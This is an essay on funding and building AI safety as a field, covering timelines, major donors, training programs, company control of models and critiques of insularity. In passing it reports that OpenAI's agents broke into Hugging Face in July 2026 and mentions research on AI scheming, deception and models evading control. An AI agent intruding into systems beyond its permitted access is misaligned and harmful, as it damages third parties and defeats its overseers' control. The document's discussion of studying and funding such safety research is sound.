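*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people should still start research they don't have time to finish, because AI may take it over. People can direct an AI's research much better if they already understand the problem. The argument applies most to theoretical work, such as decision theory, that might otherwise take decades to become useful. AI could also speed up steps that have to happen one after another, which hiring more people can't do.

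Recent results in mathematics make this more plausible. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that over ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, along with several other results. People still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and worked out what the results meant.

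Readers of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* raised several objections. One was that work on distant theory takes time away from safeguards for current systems, and one reader thought that short timelines cut the value of such theory by about a factor of ten. Another reader expected AI companies to keep most of their computing power for their own priorities, so researchers would have to convince company leaders that an agenda deserved it. A third replied that outsiders could do the work themselves if just one company sold access to its models.

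The most serious objection is that an AI with bad goals might do bad safety research. Even when a computer can check a proof, people still have to judge whether the theorem captures what they mean by "safe". Human researchers therefore have a reason to concentrate on stating problems clearly and finding ways to check the answers, even if they leave most of the solving to AI.

### Planning for slower futures

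*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the AI research group Forethought, considers three futures, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A patron should compare them by multiplying how likely each future is, how much a project would reduce the risk of AI taking over, and how good that future would be if AI did not take over.

Forethought judges the 2035 future to be 30–50% better than the 2027 one, mainly because a very fast change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Preventing takeover would be worth more in the better future, so if both dates were equally likely, a project aimed at 2027 would have to reduce takeover risk 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may manage that, but donors may not, because new organizations can't make good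 use of large sums so quickly.

The note is rough by its own description, and nobody can test a claim that one future is 30% better than another. But the forecasts give a simpler reason to keep some slow projects. On Erdil's forecast, a ten-year project that starts now has a better than even chance of finishing before full automation. Even Legg's newer forecast of 65% leaves a 35% chance that minimal AGI will not arrive before 2028, and some safety work would still be useful after it arrived. A patron who is unsure which forecast to believe should discount slow projects heavily but still fund the best ones.

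### Fast and slow levers

In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Leong (2022) estimates that a local AI safety group might take 19 years to have its full effect. The founders spend two years developing good programs, two expanding them and five running the group. Its members then need five years to become capable researchers and do useful work for another five. The earliest members could contribute much sooner. Some readers replied that recruiting established researchers, officials or executives would be quicker, and one had the impression that many leading safety researchers did good work within about a year.

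The times below are rough estimates of when a lever could produce its first useful results, based mostly on the cases in earlier sections:

| Lever | First useful results | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expert report on one narrow question | Weeks to months | Charney's group |
| Shared equipment or computing | Months | Chips from MOSIS in four to ten weeks |
| Plans that use existing techniques | Under two years | Forethought favors these if time is short |
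| Shared tests | One to two years | DARPA's speech contests of 1987 and 1988 |
| Jobs and grants for people already close to the problem | One to two years | Wartime radar |
| Short courses for people in influential posts | A few years | Manne's course for judges |
| New research centers | Three to seven years | The Kennedy Institute and the Belmont Report |
| Student groups and doctoral training | Five to ten years | Leong's example |
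| Summer schools that change a discipline | About ten years | Behavioral economics |
| University chairs and departments | Ten years or more | Computer science |

Forethought adds two slow projects to the list: building up AI safety research in China, and supporting candidates for junior political office who may later reach more powerful posts.

The fast levers depend on people who are already trained. AI safety is short of senior researchers in 2026 partly because only a few dozen people worked in it in 2017. If Erdil is right about 2040, many of the people now finishing fellowships will have time to become senior researchers, and the field will need them to train others.

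## What carries over to AI safety, and what does not?

AI safety's funders can now afford almost any of the methods that built the older fields. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

The methods for finding and training people carry over fairly well. The older cases are less helpful when private companies own what the field studies, especially when those companies also employ many of its researchers and may soon provide much of its funding.

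### Who pays

80,000 Hours, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, guesses that philanthropists had given AI safety under $5 billion in total by mid-2026. Coefficient probably supplied well over half of the money through 2024. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors.

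In July 2026 a month-old nonprofit called Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient for research on AI alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and the work's computing needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

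Governments also fund the field. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 grantees. Its backers include Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, so this government program relies partly on AI companies.

Most of Anthropic's other recent grants are for related subjects. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellows who help nonprofits use AI, and $40 million for a group that lobbies for AI safeguards. The OpenAI Foundation held a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 but gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). "AI resilience" is now one of the foundation's three main programs.

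Much larger sums may follow. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger projects that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. This figure covers every cause, from malaria to museums. It comes from a simple calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe:

yearly giving = charitable assets × share paid out each year

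Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records a debate about both numbers between Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. Berger thinks assets of $400 billion are plausible but depend on the value of two volatile companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Reich doubts the payout rate, because even wealthy donors have usually given only 1–1.5% a year. With the same assets, the rate makes a large difference:

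| Share paid out each year | Basis | Yearly giving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $40 billion |
| 5% | Usual minimum for private foundations | $20 billion |
| 1.5% | Top of Reich's range for past donors | $6 billion |

If AI safety got 5% of the total, it would receive $2 billion a year at the highest rate and $300 million at the lowest. The lower figure is less than Coefficient alone gave in 2025. Reich accepts that AI donors may give faster than earlier ones, since people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to wait.

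### Gilliam's case for new Weavers

Eric Gilliam, who writes the research-history newsletter FreakTakes, argued in 2026 that AI's new donors should find several people like Warren Weaver and give each a very young field to build. Weaver put about 80% of his division's budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades, although many key experiments barely worked in the first five years. Gilliam thinks most foundations today would lose patience with such a person or fire them. He also thinks a young field needs everything at once, so a donor who spreads money over many fields may leave all of them short.

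Gilliam was writing about research in general, and his examples are mostly from biology and scientific instruments. Weaver is also a weaker model for "an extremely young field" than Gilliam suggests, because he mainly funded established disciplines such as biochemistry and left the less developed biophysics to others.

For AI safety, the best part of the proposal is having several program officers like Weaver, because the field has one dominant funder. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) admits that the foundation was slow to see how progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. Coefficient was glad that a smaller fund was already paying for some of that research. Several program officers with separate budgets would limit the damage from one officer's mistake.

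Funders' patience is harder to copy. A program that took twenty years to produce results would finish after most of the dates that forecasters give for advanced AI. A long commitment also needs protection from changes in leadership, and Bernard Berelson's program at the Ford Foundation had no such protection.

### The case for training more people

Coefficient's staff make a different argument from history, based on their own grants. Their capacity-building team spent over $150 million in 2025 on fellowships, courses, workshops and student groups. They argue that a researcher who spends a few months persuading an equally able friend to enter the field may add the friend's whole career of research in exchange for those months.

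In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When it asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organization the team funded. University groups came up most often, at 25%.

Another example is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced ones. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes how MATS began in 2019 as a student side project with a $250,000 grant. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

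Like most histories of successful fields, this evidence overrepresents successes. The survey largely missed people who attended a program and then left, and some of the funded organizations helped find the respondents. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, so many of its alumni might have done well without it. But it seems likely that some participants changed careers because of these programs, and a small share is enough to justify them because a workshop takes few resources compared with a career.

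The programs may have trained too many people for the same job. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (guneyulasturker, 2025) reports the common complaint that AI safety's training is "over-optimized for researchers". Grantmakers, for one, are in short supply. Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants in March 2026. If they direct $1 billion in a year, each directs an average of about $17–33 million. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, saw it turn down or delay promising proposals because nobody had time to examine them.

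### Companies own the systems

Max Delbrück's students could study phages with glassware and an incubator. Transformer reports that training one of the most advanced AI models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. No university can do this, so many researchers feel they have to join a company to do relevant work. However, some company employees have little more access to models than academics do.

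A company also decides what its researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances. The employee said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review. This is one anonymous account, but the incentive it describes would exist at any company that sells what its scientists study.

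Outsiders can still do some important work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November, so it had experts ready when OpenAI needed them, much as the Hastings Center did when the government needed advice on bioethics. But OpenAI chose to invite the investigators, and another company might not.

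Many questions also don't require the largest models. Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing for theory and smaller experiments but says it needs "no large training runs". Company ownership even has one advantage, because a few companies could adopt a useful safeguard very quickly, whereas bioethicists had to win over thousands of hospitals.

### Jobs and donations that depend on AI companies

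On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. According to the company, an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had discussed the firings would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

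OpenAI did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge the dispute. A company may have good reasons to protect sensitive information, but it can also decide what counts as sensitive. A tenured professor who criticizes AI companies has much more protection than someone who works for one.

The money has a similar problem. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, the charitable commitments of the company and its employees were worth an estimated $156 billion. Two trading days later, the same calculation gave $144 billion, according to Canelakes. The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but these pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to the company's filing. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative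 of frontier AI valuations".

Even Coefficient has a connection to Anthropic through Moskovitz, an early investor in the company. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally. But the nonprofit may still have more to give if Anthropic does well. Donors with large holdings might hesitate to support rules that would lower the share price, even if nobody asked them to.

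There are some good replies. Most of Coefficient's present budget comes from a Facebook fortune, so a fall in AI shares would mainly threaten the budget's expected growth. Donors can also end the dependence by selling their shares and giving cash, although Anthropic's founders may have to wait up to a year to sell. And safety funding that rises with AI's value would be largest when companies are building the most powerful systems, much like the fixed share of the genome budget that went to ethics. However, funding would track AI progress imperfectly, because share prices can fall when borrowing gets expensive, even if AI is advancing just as fast.

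Having several patrons would reduce the risk further. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, got over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from funders that included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). But the protection would be weaker if the donors all owned AI shares.

### Safety research can make AI more capable

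A better ultracentrifuge sped up biology, which was what Weaver wanted. A discovery in AI safety might also speed up the technology that the field's funders are worried about.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, trained systems on people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. They wanted a way to give AI goals that programmers could not easily write down. Companies later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions, which made the chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

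Other safety work has commercial value too. Coefficient supported Theorem, a research nonprofit that became a startup, to develop ways of proving that AI-written code does what it should. If these methods work, people could trust AI with more programming. Even a test of dangerous abilities gives developers a score they can try to raise.

The best defense of such work is that companies are more likely to use a safety method if it also improves their product. They also have a strong reason to invent profitable methods themselves, so the safety researchers may have made the method available only slightly sooner. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has a reliable way to compare the safety gained with the time lost. Patrons who worry about this can favor work with little commercial use, which companies are also less likely to pay for, such as precautions against models that try to evade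 control.

The National Security Agency faced a version of this problem when it funded quantum computing, but it had a possible remedy, because mathematicians could design new codes before anyone built a quantum computer.

### No agreed measure of success

DARPA scored the systems in its speech contests by how many words they got right. AI safety has no comparable overall score, and its main purpose is to prevent events that may never happen.

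In global health, Coefficient looks for grants where each dollar does over 2,000 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It doesn't apply this test to AI safety, where, according to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, conversations with colleagues, gut feeling and how similar grants turned out.

Some critics want AI safety funders to publish scoring rubrics, as many government programs and foundations do. Applicants could then see what a funder wanted, and grantmakers would find it harder to favor their friends. But a rubric can't solve the main problem, which is judging whether work makes anyone safer. A policy group could score well on meetings with officials, or a laboratory on citations, without reducing the risks from AI.

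Molecular biology and bioethics also grew without an agreed measure, so AI safety doesn't need one to become a successful field. Researchers can also measure narrower things. Coefficient paid for Cybench, which tests how well models can hack computers and has become part of pre-release safety testing. Such tests help governments decide which systems need precautions but can't show that the precautions will work.

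### Models change faster than students can graduate

A student who starts a six-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2032, after several of the dates forecasters give for AI matching human experts. Publishing is quicker but can still seem slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a wait he compared to three years in other fields.

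Resolution gives this as a reason to work outside universities. It wants theorists and experimenters to work in close teams, with AI doing part of the reasoning, and it pays well above academic salaries. Its founders think research at "academic speed" can't keep up with companies that have more money and get results faster.

Speed matters less for people who learn skills that outlast a particular model. A student who learns to design a fair experiment or prove a theorem can apply that skill to the next system, and can publish useful work long before graduating. Patrons still fund universities. In December 2025, the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for safer AI agents. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists Schmidt Sciences grants of $300,000 to $1 million for finding and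 correcting deceptive behavior in language models. These are ordinary sums for a university laboratory, but Resolution's grant is nearly 400 times as large as Waterloo's.

### The charge of insularity

Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient, argues that AI safety has cut itself off from useful criticism. Many of its researchers live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, know each other socially, and depend on the same few donors. Language researchers complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of AI models often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with earlier work.

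Transformer also describes a paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with studies of ape language from about 50 years ago. The paper treats scheming as a serious risk, but warns that a small group who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behavior, as the ape researchers did when they hoped to find language.

The computer scientist David Krueger listed three reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were busy with other things. Others point out that peer review is slow and often poor, and that some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Discussion on online forums can be faster and more detailed.

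The complaints about peer review are fair, and much of machine learning already relies on papers that researchers post before review. Krueger's first reason is less convincing, because close colleagues are likely to share assumptions and miss the same mistakes. Peer review also gives outsiders some reason to trust a result, which matters if researchers want governments to act on it.

The charge may be getting weaker for researchers, since Transformer also reports that safety research is gaining ground in traditional computer science departments. It fits much better for the people who choose what to fund, because there are so few of them and they rely heavily on each other's judgment.

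Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology never persuaded mainstream chemists, thinks AI safety has narrowed its thinking in a similar way. In a reply to guneyulasturker, he objects that the field treats every sufficiently capable AI as something like an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. Evolution gave animals these traits, but engineers could organize intelligence differently and perhaps more safely. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that worrying about AI agents was reasonable, but not that developers had to build them. A patron who assumed they did would have little reason to fund alternatives.
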